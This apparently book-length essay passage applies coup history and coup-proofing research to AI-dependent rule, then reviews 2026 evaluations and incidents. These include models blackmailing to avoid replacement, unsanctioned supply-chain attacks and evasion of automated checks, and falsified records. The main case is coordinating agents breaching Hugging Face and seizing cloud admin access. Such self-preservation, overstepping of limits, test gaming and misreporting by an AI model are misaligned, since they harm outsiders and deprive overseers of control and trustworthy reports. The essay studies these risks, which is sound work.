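This supports Harari's claim that autocrats have more to fear from their subordinates than from crowds. It fits less well with his example of an isolated strongman, whom he thinks an AI could easily manipulate, because human insiders have found that kind of dictator hardest to remove. Svolik distinguishes dictators whose allies can still threaten to remove them from *established autocrats*, who have gathered too much power for that. An ambitious dictator may reach that position in stages, taking a little more power each time while his allies hesitate because they cannot be sure a rebellion would succeed. Established autocrats seldom fall to their inner circle. A foreign invasion removed Saddam Hussein, an uprising removed Muammar Qaddafi, and Stalin died of a stroke.

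An AI might succeed where the ruler's human rivals failed, because it would not have to survive years of purges as a rival politician would. It might even gain power over the ruler the way he gained power over his allies. If the AI asked for slightly more authority each year, he might never consider any one request serious enough to justify the trouble of shutting the AI down.

Svolik's count is good evidence about coups, but it can't be used to estimate how often dictators become puppets, because it also omits rulers who lose power without losing office. A Merovingian king in 700 or a Japanese emperor in 1700 would not appear in it. Neither would the head of an AI-dependent regime, whose rule might look unusually stable.

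### The guardianship dilemma

An army strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to overthrow him. Political scientists call this the *guardianship dilemma*. A ruler with dangerous enemies therefore seems to be in danger from his own army too, because he has to build a powerful one.

*The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) argues that this reasoning is flawed. An army that overthrows the government must then deal with the state's enemies itself. Suppose it has an 80% chance of overthrowing the ruler. If it would then have a 90% chance of holding off a weak enemy, its chance of achieving both is 72%. If it would have only a 30% chance against a strong enemy, the combined chance falls to 24%. A stronger outside threat can therefore make the army more loyal. McMahon and Slantchev's correction to the article cites two studies that found coups to be less likely during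 wars and crises. The Mamluks' timing also fits, since they killed Turanshah after beating the crusaders.

Human coups are dangerous in wartime partly because they split the officers and confuse the chain of command, so foreign threats have given rulers some protection. A misaligned AI in charge of a national army would also face foreign enemies. But once the ruler contributes little to the fighting, the AI might remove him without weakening the country's defence much. Foreign threats would then protect him less than they protected earlier rulers.

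Soldiers can also bring down a ruler by not defending him. Paine argues in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that dictators fear competent armies mainly because such armies often survive a change of regime, and so have little reason to save the old one. In Romania in December 1989, as Svolik recounts, the army refused to keep using force against protesters. Within three days Nicolae Ceaușescu was under arrest, and he and his wife were soon dead. Police robots that stayed in their depots during an uprising could have the same effect. AI might end up with the power only if the robots were misaligned. If they had stayed put because they were trained not to fire on civilians, power would probably pass to the protesters or to whoever led them.

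### Coup-proofing

Political scientists use the term coup-proofing for the methods rulers have developed to protect themselves from their own forces. *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan, 1999) describes how rulers did this in Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria. They gave the most sensitive posts to relatives and members of trusted communities. They also built a second armed force alongside the regular army, and several security agencies that watched the army and one another.

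De Bruin (2020), in *How to Prevent Coups d'État*, used data from more than a hundred countries to test whether rival forces protect rulers from coups. She found that coups were less likely to succeed against rulers who had them. Plotters find it harder to coordinate several organisations, and a rival force may have its own reasons to resist them. But rival forces did not clearly deter attempts, and creating a new one made an attempt more likely in the following year. Officers who expect to lose money and influence have a reason to act before the new force is ready. Turanshah provoked a similar reaction when he promoted his own men.

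The warning about timing may also apply to a ruler who has AI systems from different developers check one another. A misaligned system that learned its replacement was in training would have more reason to act immediately, so a ruler might be safest introducing the rival before he depends on the first system.

Coup-proofing has usually made armies less effective. Paine's *Crafting the Dictator's Military* examines the choice between a personally loyal army and a professional one that fights outside threats more efficiently. A dictator who makes his cousin a general gets someone who has reason to be loyal, because he will probably lose power if the dictator does, but who may be a bad general. AI could weaken this trade-off, because developers might be able to train personal loyalty into the most capable system available. If the training worked, the ruler would be safer from his guards than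 past emperors were.

### Differences between human guards and AI

Human guards had ambitions before they entered the ruler's service. Sejanus wanted to marry into the imperial family, and Pippin wanted a crown for himself and his sons. A ruler could assume that nearly any general would enjoy wealth and power, and the main uncertainty was whether the general would get the chance to take them. With AI, the motive is uncertain too. Past coups are therefore useful evidence about what happens when armed subordinates have an opportunity, but the rate at which generals rebelled does not apply to systems that may not want to rule.

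Generals also had to recruit other people, any of whom might reveal the plot. Sejanus lost the Guard in a morning because his men had their own interests and Macro could pay them. A disloyal AI would be more dangerous than a disloyal general in this respect, because a thousand copies of one model would not need separate bribes or persuasion if they already shared an aim, and a bonus would not divide them.

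A ruler can examine an AI adviser in ways that were impossible with a general. He could give the same reports to a fresh copy, with the names changed, and see whether it made the same accusations. He could also restore a version from before he had any reason to distrust it, or have the system retrained. Tiberius could not test Sejanus in these ways, and could only keep him or get rid of him. The modern ruler's advantages are large, but they depend on having someone who can run the tests and understand the results.

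A human minister can also hold office for only one lifetime. The mayors of the palace needed several generations to replace the Merovingian kings, and their family nearly lost its position more than once when a mayor died and his relatives fought over the succession. An AI system could hold the same office through many reigns, and each new ruler would know less than the last about how the country had worked without it.

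Human usurpers usually wanted the title eventually, because it helped them win other people's obedience. Pippin, for example, consulted the pope before taking the crown. An AI that needed little human cooperation might never bother to depose anyone, which would make it harder to tell a ruler from a figurehead.

The head of an AI-dependent regime may be in the weakest position when he needs to replace the AI system. Rome had many officers who could command the Guard, and Macro took over on the day Sejanus fell. The head of an AI-dependent regime would have no such replacement unless he had kept a separately developed system or a trained human staff in reserve, out of reach of the system it was meant to replace.

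## Experiments on whose ends AI models serve

If a ruler could not guess an AI system's motives as he could a general's, he would have to test them. Researchers have begun to test what current models do when the interests of the model, its operator and other people conflict. A model might act for itself, for whoever gives it orders, or for neither, for example by finishing a task in a way its operator would have forbidden. Researchers cannot observe motives directly, so they have to build situations in which different motives would lead to different actions.

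### Models that turn on their employer

In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of whether models would behave like disloyal employees. The study gave 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers jobs at fictional companies. Each company then planned to replace the model, took a new direction that conflicted with the model's assigned goal, or did both. In the best-known scenario, the model also read emails revealing that the executive behind its replacement was having an affair.

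In experiments, models that would normally refuse harmful requests sometimes resorted to blackmail or corporate espionage, and in extreme scenarios took actions that could have led to someone's death. At least some models from every major developer behaved this way. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces a summary in which Anthropic attributes this behavior to deliberate strategic reasoning rather than confusion and says it knew of no such case in real use.

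The result fits the argument that almost any goal gives a system a reason to avoid replacement. But the researchers supplied the goal and designed scenarios that left the model few harmless ways to protect it. The study therefore shows that models can reason their way to harming an employer, but not how often they would do so in ordinary work. It also provides little evidence about whether models seek more power, because the most a model could gain from blackmail was keeping its current role. Still, a system that frightens an executive out of replacing it meets the replacement test, at least for the moment.

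Some newer models have done better in related tests. Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100. When the instructions explained how inaccurate data would harm welfare, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs. At its earlier rate, it would have done so in about 34. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, found no unprompted sabotage when it asked Astra to help with AI safety research at a simulated company.

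CaML's *Coercion and deception in AI-to-AI management* (2026) tested how a manager model treated a subordinate model that refused a task. Unlike the other developers' models, Anthropic's models neither threatened the subordinate nor falsely reported success. The false reports matter more to a ruler than the threats do. If AI systems supervise other AI systems and invent good results, he loses control of the information he receives, even though no system has tried to overthrow him.

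### What models learn from writing about AI

A model may resist replacement partly because it has read so many accounts of AI doing so. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four versions of a language model from scratch. The first read ordinary web text. The second read web text with most discussion of AI removed. The third read ordinary text plus invented documents about AI systems misbehaving, which made up about 1% of its training text. The fourth read ordinary text plus a similar quantity of invented documents about AI systems behaving well when the stakes are high.

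The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 questions, each with a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. The misaligned action always offered something useful for many purposes, such as more resources or a way to avoid shutdown. In one question, based on a passage from *AI 2027*, the model is designing its successor. It can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals, or to the model's own values while the successor appears loyal to the developers.

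The second choice would amount to a secret loyalty with no human beneficiary. If every generation made that choice, one line of AI systems would keep control of whatever work people gave it, so this question concerns concentration of power as well as loss of human control.

The table shows how often each version chose the misaligned action. The researchers had written fictional documents to match the first set of questions but not the second.

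| What the model read | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

A model that answered at random would choose the misaligned action half the time, so 45% is weak evidence that the first version tended to seek power. The fall from 40% to 6% on the unmatched questions is more informative, because the model had not simply read the answers to them. The documents about misbehaving AI had a weaker effect, and none on the unmatched questions.

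Commercial models go through later training that teaches them to be helpful and safe. After a simple version of this training, and when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model previously trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

This is evidence against the idea that a capable system must come to favour power whatever its training, since a fairly small amount of text changed these models' choices a good deal. But the models were far smaller than the leading ones and could not have carried out a complicated plan, and the researchers measured only their hypothetical choices. Like the training methods that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung discuss, this one could serve a dictator, who might use similar documents to teach a model that good AI systems always obey him.

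### Attacks that nobody ordered

The choices become more realistic when a model can act over many steps. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI gave it cybersecurity challenges that earlier attempts had failed to solve. Internet access in the test environment seemed to have been left on by accident. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), other language models simulated everything Astra interacted with, so it could not harm a real system. To see what the model would attempt, the testers also switched off the filters that normally block such activity.

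Astra completed a *supply-chain attack*, which puts malicious code into software to reach the people who use it, in 29.2% of runs. Nobody had asked for one, and the targets were outside the exercise. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). In some runs, Astra invented identities to deceive the software's developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. Some of the difference between the models may reflect skill, since a weaker model might try an attack and fail to finish it.

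Astra asked for permission first in 81% of runs, according to OpenAI's system card, whereas the two older models never did. An automated reply told Astra to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval even after noting that the reply was probably automated. The system card reports that Astra sometimes (27%) went ahead after receiving only automated messages.

The system card also gives an earlier AISI result that is hard to compare with the 29.2%. When the instructions did not mention whether the internet was out of bounds, Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (about 12%). When they ruled it out more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. The two sets of figures may come from different versions of the test. Even so, the drop suggests that most of the attacks depended on an ambiguity in the instructions.

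OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models in the opposite order. In one test, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking problems and planted an easier but forbidden target. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. In another test, the models met barriers such as a denied login while doing office work. Sol looked for a way around the barriers in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

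Astra looks much better behaved than Sol in one kind of hacking exercise and much worse in another. Someone deciding how far to trust Astra with an army would learn little from either number alone. The rates seem to depend heavily on the details of the situation, which would be surprising if they measured a single general tendency to break rules.

### Overstepping a task

A system seeking power would presumably try to gain something it could keep. It might hold on to its access after finishing the task, collect money or computing power the task did not require, or interfere with its own replacement. In the AISI simulations, Astra attacked outsiders to solve the problem the testers had given it. Those attacks were seriously wrong, but they may not have been an attempt to gain power.

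OpenAI reaches a similar conclusion from coding work. It reran 54,218 of its employees' past tasks with both Astra and Sol, and an automated monitor raised 34 serious flags for misbehaviour by Astra and 73 for Sol. In one case, Astra took a secret access key from a running service so that it could read messages, though the user had only asked it to investigate duplicate notifications. OpenAI attributes most such behaviour to overeagerness and to a habit of assuming that anything not clearly forbidden is allowed. Neither model received a flag in OpenAI's highest category, which is for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. IT Brief UK reports that AISI gave a similar explanation for an agent's behaviour in a real incident, saying that the agent was persistently pursuing the objective it had been given.

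Such behaviour seems common. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. This counts against the idea that AI systems would carry out a dictator's wishes and nothing else, but it isn't much evidence that they would seek to replace him.

But the distinction might not protect a ruler for long. Suppose the system that runs the president's food ministry has orders to keep every province supplied, and she then decides to send grain to the army instead. An overeager system might treat her decision as an obstacle and work around it. It would have no interest in governing, but it would have won an open conflict with her. If it also protected the food supply from her future decisions, its conduct would be hard to distinguish from seeking power.

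OpenAI has treated overstepping as a reason to hold back a model. It released Astra, which it considers better aligned than Sol, but in September 2026 it shelved the planned public release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* links the decision to concern that existing safeguards might not be enough for future models. The decision is better evidence of what OpenAI would tolerate than of the model's aims. AISI has since tested a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, but *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) examines whether the models could break into a well-defended network and does not settle whether they would choose to.

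### Models that recognise a test

Many of these results are weaker evidence because the models may have detected that they were being tested. In Apollo's tests, Astra wrote in its reasoning that it might be under evaluation in 41.1% of samples at one high setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence either way, partly for this reason and partly because it had only three days for the evaluation.

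A model's awareness that it is being tested could bias a result in either direction. If a model suspects a test in half of its runs, always behaves well in those runs, and misbehaves in 4% of the others, testers will see a rate of 2%, which is half the rate they should expect in real use. But a model might instead misbehave only when it is confident that no one can get hurt, much like a person playing a video game. Testers could then see it attack in 29% of runs when the rate in real use might be zero.

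AISI says the main limitation of its Astra simulations is that Astra often considered the possibility that its environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out errors in the simulation. The attacks still matter, because a model that behaves recklessly whenever it believes it is in a simulation is safe only if it never mistakes a real environment for a simulated one. Anthropic found that Claude had been connected to the open internet in several evaluations after being told that it was in a simulation.

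OpenAI tried to account for evaluation awareness in its coding comparison. Astra's reasoning showed such awareness in 9.6% of cases and Sol's in 2.8%. On tasks where neither model mentioned being evaluated, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. That makes it less likely that awareness explains the improvement, although a model can suspect a test without writing so.

### Helping a person take power

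Models that reliably served their operators might help them seize power. Developers have tested for years whether models would help with terrorism, fraud or hacking, but *SocialHarmBench* (2025) points out that such tests mostly neglected surveillance, censorship and other abuses of government. For *The Dictatorship Eval*, Hall, a political scientist, wrote 138 scenarios based on the methods of past authoritarians. They included building a mass surveillance system, spreading disinformation, and using a company's data to find and target its critics. In March 2026 he tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.2 on them.

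Other language models graded the answers from 1 to 5, and Hall counted a score of 4 or more as resistance. Claude and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Gemini resisted most. Grok complied with half, and DeepSeek with nearly 80%. For example, GPT-5.4 refused to build a facial-recognition system for identifying protest organisers, while Grok designed a court reform that would end judicial independence but look like modernisation.

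The differences between the models almost disappeared when the request was a routine programming job. Hall asked the models to fix or improve software plainly meant for repression, such as a social credit database, and all five complied nearly every time. Opus 4.6 sometimes raised a concern but did the work anyway, and very occasionally refused. This seems closer to how AI would help a real autocrat, who would rarely need to tell the system maintaining his databases what he planned to do. Human officials have often helped autocrats in the same way, by attending to their own small part of the work.

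The refusals are hard to classify as loyalty to anyone. A model that refuses a would-be dictator is not acting for him, but it may only be following its developer's rules. Hall presents both sides of the argument over whether models should refuse such requests. One side argues that as models do more of society's work, they need values of their own, or bad people will use them as tools. The other replies that the same request could come from a legitimate administration, and that private companies should not decide which orders an elected government may give. Each refusal takes a little power away from the person giving the order, and it is not always clear who gains it.

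Hall thinks people should worry less about AI becoming a dictator and more about officials and company employees using it to control others. His results are better evidence for the second worry than against the first, because he did not test what the models would do for themselves. He also notes that the test cannot measure what the head of an AI company could do by changing the model. So even if public models refuse strangers' requests, that may not stop the people best placed to carry out a coup.

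Live in the Future's *The Alignment Tax* reports that, in a later round covering 20 models, Claude Fable 5 refused 91% of the requests and Llama 4 Maverick refused none. A plotter who could choose between suppliers could therefore have found compliant models, although the most compliant ones may also be less capable.

### Hidden loyalties

Researchers have already trained simple hidden dispositions into models. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave the year as 2024. Later standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. In 2025, AISI, working with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, concluded that outsiders may be able to corrupt a model's training text more easily than people had believed.

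Auditors can also detect hidden aims. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth, which had less access to the model and its training data, failed. A government that buys AI from a secretive supplier also has limited access.

The behavior in these experiments falls far short of the secret loyalty that would make a coup possible. A model that reacts to a date follows a fixed rule, whereas a secretly loyal system would have to work out what its master wanted in situations nobody had foreseen, keep this up for years, and pass the loyalty on to later systems.

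### The distance from the late stage

A person could have ended every experiment so far, but that may not be possible in the late stage. No test has offered a model anything like control of a country. The disloyal models of 2025 stood to keep their own positions, and Astra stood to solve a puzzle. These experiments don't show how the models would have acted if they had already controlled a national army, and simulating an army would bring back the problem that models may recognize a test.

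The late stage would also involve many systems at once, and whether they acted together would affect whether power became concentrated. OpenAI has begun to test this by giving an agent a browsing task and letting it find a message board with instructions to misbehave, for instance by disclosing private information or promising favours. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged in 27% and never followed the instructions. Sol's result shows how easily one message might recruit many copies of a model, but agents gullible enough to obey a stranger's note would be too unreliable to sustain a conspiracy for long.

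Researchers might approximate the scenario more closely by giving an AI system months of responsibility for a simulated administration, letting its human colleagues retire, and then ordering it to help build a replacement with different goals. The same order could have tested Reeves's AI. Unlike Reeves, the researchers would still have their own experts to check whether the system had complied.

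## What deployed AI systems show so far

AI systems already do a good deal of real work, and in 2026 some broke into other organisations' computers without permission. These break-ins are better evidence of how AI behaves when its actions have consequences than simulated tests are, although most began in tests that unintentionally reached the internet. The amount of work AI does also matters, because the argument from dependence rests on the assumption that AI will one day run research, industry and armed forces.

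### How much of the work AI does

AI companies are handing much of their own research over to AI systems. Claude writes about 80% of Anthropic's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, which put the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" at 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise the work counted in this figure. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which is a reasonable shortcut while its staff can check them. A ruler who asked an AI system how much he depended on it would be in a worse position if he couldn't check the answer.

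Going from under 1% to 26% in six months is fast, but the pace of progress has not doubled in a sustained way. One likely reason is that writing code is only part of the work. The Next Web reports that human review of code now holds Anthropic back. The company calls this an example of Amdahl's law, which says that when one stage of a process speeds up, the slower stages limit the overall speed. Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which people spend 80 writing code and 20 reviewing it. The project would take 28 days if AI wrote the code ten times as fast, and would still take 20 if AI wrote it instantly.

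A company in this position can go faster only by shortening the review, but its staff also rely on the review to find out what the AI has done. So far, staff are still doing the review. If the 26% figure is about right, people also lead roughly three-quarters of the research at a company with strong reasons to automate it, so even this field has not reached the late stage.

The Decoder summarises three possible futures described by Anthropic: progress stalls, people keep control of the direction while AI does more of the work, or AI improves itself without human involvement. Anthropic places itself on the second path, where a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. That path could still concentrate a great deal of power, but the 100 people would hold it.

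Industry is further behind. McKinsey's August 2026 survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. An agent is an AI model that uses tools to work through a task over many steps. Only 37% of respondents reported any effect on operating profit. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a similar gap in software, where AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of new software by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. Companies that are scaling up agents may be using them for anything from customer complaints to accounts, and could in most cases go back to employing people, so the economy is still far from depending on AI to keep running.

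Armed forces publish much less about what they delegate to AI, so the public evidence is more rules than measurements. The US Department of Defense's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. This allows a lot of automation, since a commander who approves a list of targets in a few seconds is formally exercising judgement. But armies still consist mostly of people, and a general planning a coup would need many of them to cooperate. Armed forces therefore seem far from the late stage, though secrecy makes this the least certain of the three judgements.

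### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The fullest accounts are a technical report by OpenAI and an outside inquiry, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

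The behaviour started two months earlier, during training. On 12 May an agent needed a file it could not reach and left a note asking for it on an internal server that supplied agents with software. Other agents found the note and began leaving their own, so the server became a message board for agents that OpenAI had meant to work separately.

In early July OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether AI can find and use weaknesses in software. It switched off the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. The test designers estimate that about 30% to 40% of the tasks are, by mistake, impossible to complete in the required way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and on 8 July one of them posted a request for help on the software server. About 1,200 agents eventually joined the new message board, and by 13 July they had exchanged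 more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours, the agents worked out how to cheat by generating the secret code that proved a task was complete. But they had read a paper about the test and expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained the code. OpenAI was not using any such check, so the agents could have submitted the code and passed. Instead, they spent the next few days looking for ways to fool the scorer they expected.

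The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to search its private data for information about how the scorer worked. About 700 agents took part, including more than 90% of the 533 that had been active on the board for at least four hours beforehand. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own commands on Hugging Face's live systems, gained administrator-level access to some of them, and downloaded four private collections of code.

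Around 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the inquiry identified as the attack's most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended their runs, but could not identify it. Hugging Face ended the attack the next day by locking out the remaining agents, but the attack had already lost most of its force for reasons nobody has explained publicly.

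### How long OpenAI took to notice

OpenAI had several chances to discover the problem earlier, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes as missed warnings. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to agents in an ExploitGym run that were using the software server to communicate. The staff on call advised that the run could continue. A week later the agents overloaded the server, and OpenAI discovered that they had given themselves administrator access to it. OpenAI took the server offline, replaced it, and restarted the tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for such incidents did not yet understand what the message board meant.

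Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July another alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents again, and on 20 July it found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among their files. When it asked Hugging Face to cancel them, it learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled two while responding to the attack. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI found out its own agents were the attackers. By then, nine days had passed since the attack began, and almost ten weeks since the first note.

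Meanwhile, OpenAI still had uncontrolled agents in its own systems. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found key material that the earlier agents had left behind, used it to regain administrator access, and took control of part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure. Staff removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the main model's family by 23 July, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more version.

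The agents therefore held no lasting power, although their access passed to a later model without anyone planning it. This process is much simpler than each generation of AI building a secret loyalty into the next, and security staff can interrupt it by removing whatever the earlier agents left behind.

The delay is more worrying because the agents made little effort to hide from people. They often worked out how to get past automated security checks, but Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that they tried to avoid human notice. A system trying to stay hidden might have gone undetected for much longer. However, the agents were running in a research environment with the usual protections switched off, and OpenAI maintains that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the behaviour as unsafe.

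### What the agents wanted

Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared equipment, passwords or keys | 66 |
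| To explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned them the work | 25 |
| To reset the software they were supposed to break into | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

These classifications, which the inquiry had no time to check in detail, suggest that nearly all the agents were still trying to pass their test. OpenAI similarly calls the attack a byproduct of attempts to solve the tasks. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. One agent decided against deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher from a hijacked system, and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it.

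The 66 agents that sought equipment, passwords and keys fit the instrumental convergence thesis fairly well. They did not appear to be trying to run Hugging Face, but access to its systems looked useful for passing a test, and they kept acquiring more of it. Bales argued that a system with a narrow, short-term goal has little reason to seek power. These agents had a narrow goal, but many could not reach it by permitted means, and some had enough computing time to keep trying for days. A limited goal seems to offer less protection when a system cannot achieve it and has no reason to stop trying.

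The agents also knew they were exceeding their instructions. Many wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of scope. One acknowledged this, noted that its task was impossible and that its peers were attacking too, and concluded, "We should continue." One agent refused to take part. Only three to six agents across about 1,300 transcripts considered telling a person, and none did. Some agents treated the message board as the proper authority to report to.

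About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of the agents' actions, all of which seem to have been small trials meant for the imagined scorer. The purpose was cheating, but a tool for falsifying records would work equally well on a human auditor. Such records would mislead an official about what the system had done, whatever its reason for creating them.

### Whether copies cooperate

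The agents in July shared discoveries freely even when they had nothing to gain. About 95% were copies of one internal research model, and most of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and colleagues found only a few explicit trades and did not notice agents using others' work without contributing their own. This behavior was quite different from the distrust that Carlsmith thought might arise among copies of a selfish model.

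Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. One coordinator sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board during its active periods, and had other agents recruit volunteers for risky experiments. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work it assigned directly or through others. The agents also developed rules for pausing or vetoing one another's plans, and later began signing messages cryptographically after one accidentally impersonated another.

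The cooperation often broke down. Agents overwrote each other's work, and one allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a risky proposal before going ahead. The group never found the general method of cheating it was looking for, and Wijk and colleagues are unsure how much of the coordination helped.

This is some of the best evidence so far that many copies of a model could act almost as a single political actor, which matters for whether power would concentrate in AI systems or merely shift to them. But the agents had an unusually easy problem, because one could pass its test without making another fail, so they had nothing to divide. Systems that had taken over a country would have to settle whose aims the country served. OpenAI had also trained the main model to be persistent and to work with other agents, which may explain much of the behaviour. Developers have commercial reasons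 to keep training models for both traits, so later models may well share them.

### Investigating with the help of a suspect

Outsiders know this much about the attack because OpenAI let three investigators spend six days on its premises. OpenAI chose the dates the inquiry could examine and could redact confidential material. The investigators had no access to the main model, which OpenAI had locked away, and did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

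Many of the transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an AI model that had taken part in the attack, to read them. Sol wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to catch. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. Wijk and colleagues have no specific evidence that Sol lied to them, but cannot rule it out.

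The investigators needed help from the kind of AI system they were checking, and the inquiry would have been impossible in the time available without it. They could still read selected passages themselves and question nine OpenAI researchers, but their reliance on AI is a small example of the difficulty an AI-dependent regime would face.

### Other unauthorised actions

Other developers have had similar trouble. In July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had breached three organisations during misconfigured security tests. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, counts five known cases across disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Cross also reports that agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs by AISI, or about 8%. If that rate held for ordinary work, agents would take unauthorised action in about 800 of every 10,000 tasks.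 Such tests probably prompt more unauthorised action than ordinary work does, so the true rate might be far lower, but even a low rate produces many incidents when a company runs enough copies of an agent.

The known cases may also be a small part of the total. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. That number alone does not show how many were serious. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

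California sued OpenAI on 16 November. YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026) reports the state's claim that the company lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing and missed warnings before the July attack. No court has ruled on these allegations. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI denies systematically neglecting safety and argues that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem all the large developers share.

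In an October case, it was much clearer what had provoked the agents. The research company Trajectory Labs asked about 40 agents for the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and repeatedly told them never to stop or give up. According to andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, which relays a report by BleepingComputer, the agents probed the website of Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, and posed as its staff. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents noticed and went back to the real one. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this.

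These agents had been trained or told to persist, and they did so past the point where any sensible employee would have stopped. This suggests a fairly easy remedy, which is to let agents report that a task is impossible and to reward them for stopping. A ruler could use the same remedy, though he would have to accept reports from his systems that they could not carry out some of his orders.

One recent case is harder to explain in this way. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that on 18 November OpenAI disclosed an incident in which an agent wrote scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent's working memory had just been reset, and it never ran the scripts. OpenAI suspects the behaviour was a side effect of training models to resist malicious instructions hidden in text, but is uncertain. A single set of unused scripts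 is weak evidence of a hidden aim, but the incident does show that a developer can study an agent's conduct closely and still not know why it acted that way.

### Whether OpenAI lost control

A United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks the July events were already a significant loss of control. He said in November that escaped agents had taken over a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure, and that something similar could easily happen in financial markets. In a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the three investigators called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one people will get.

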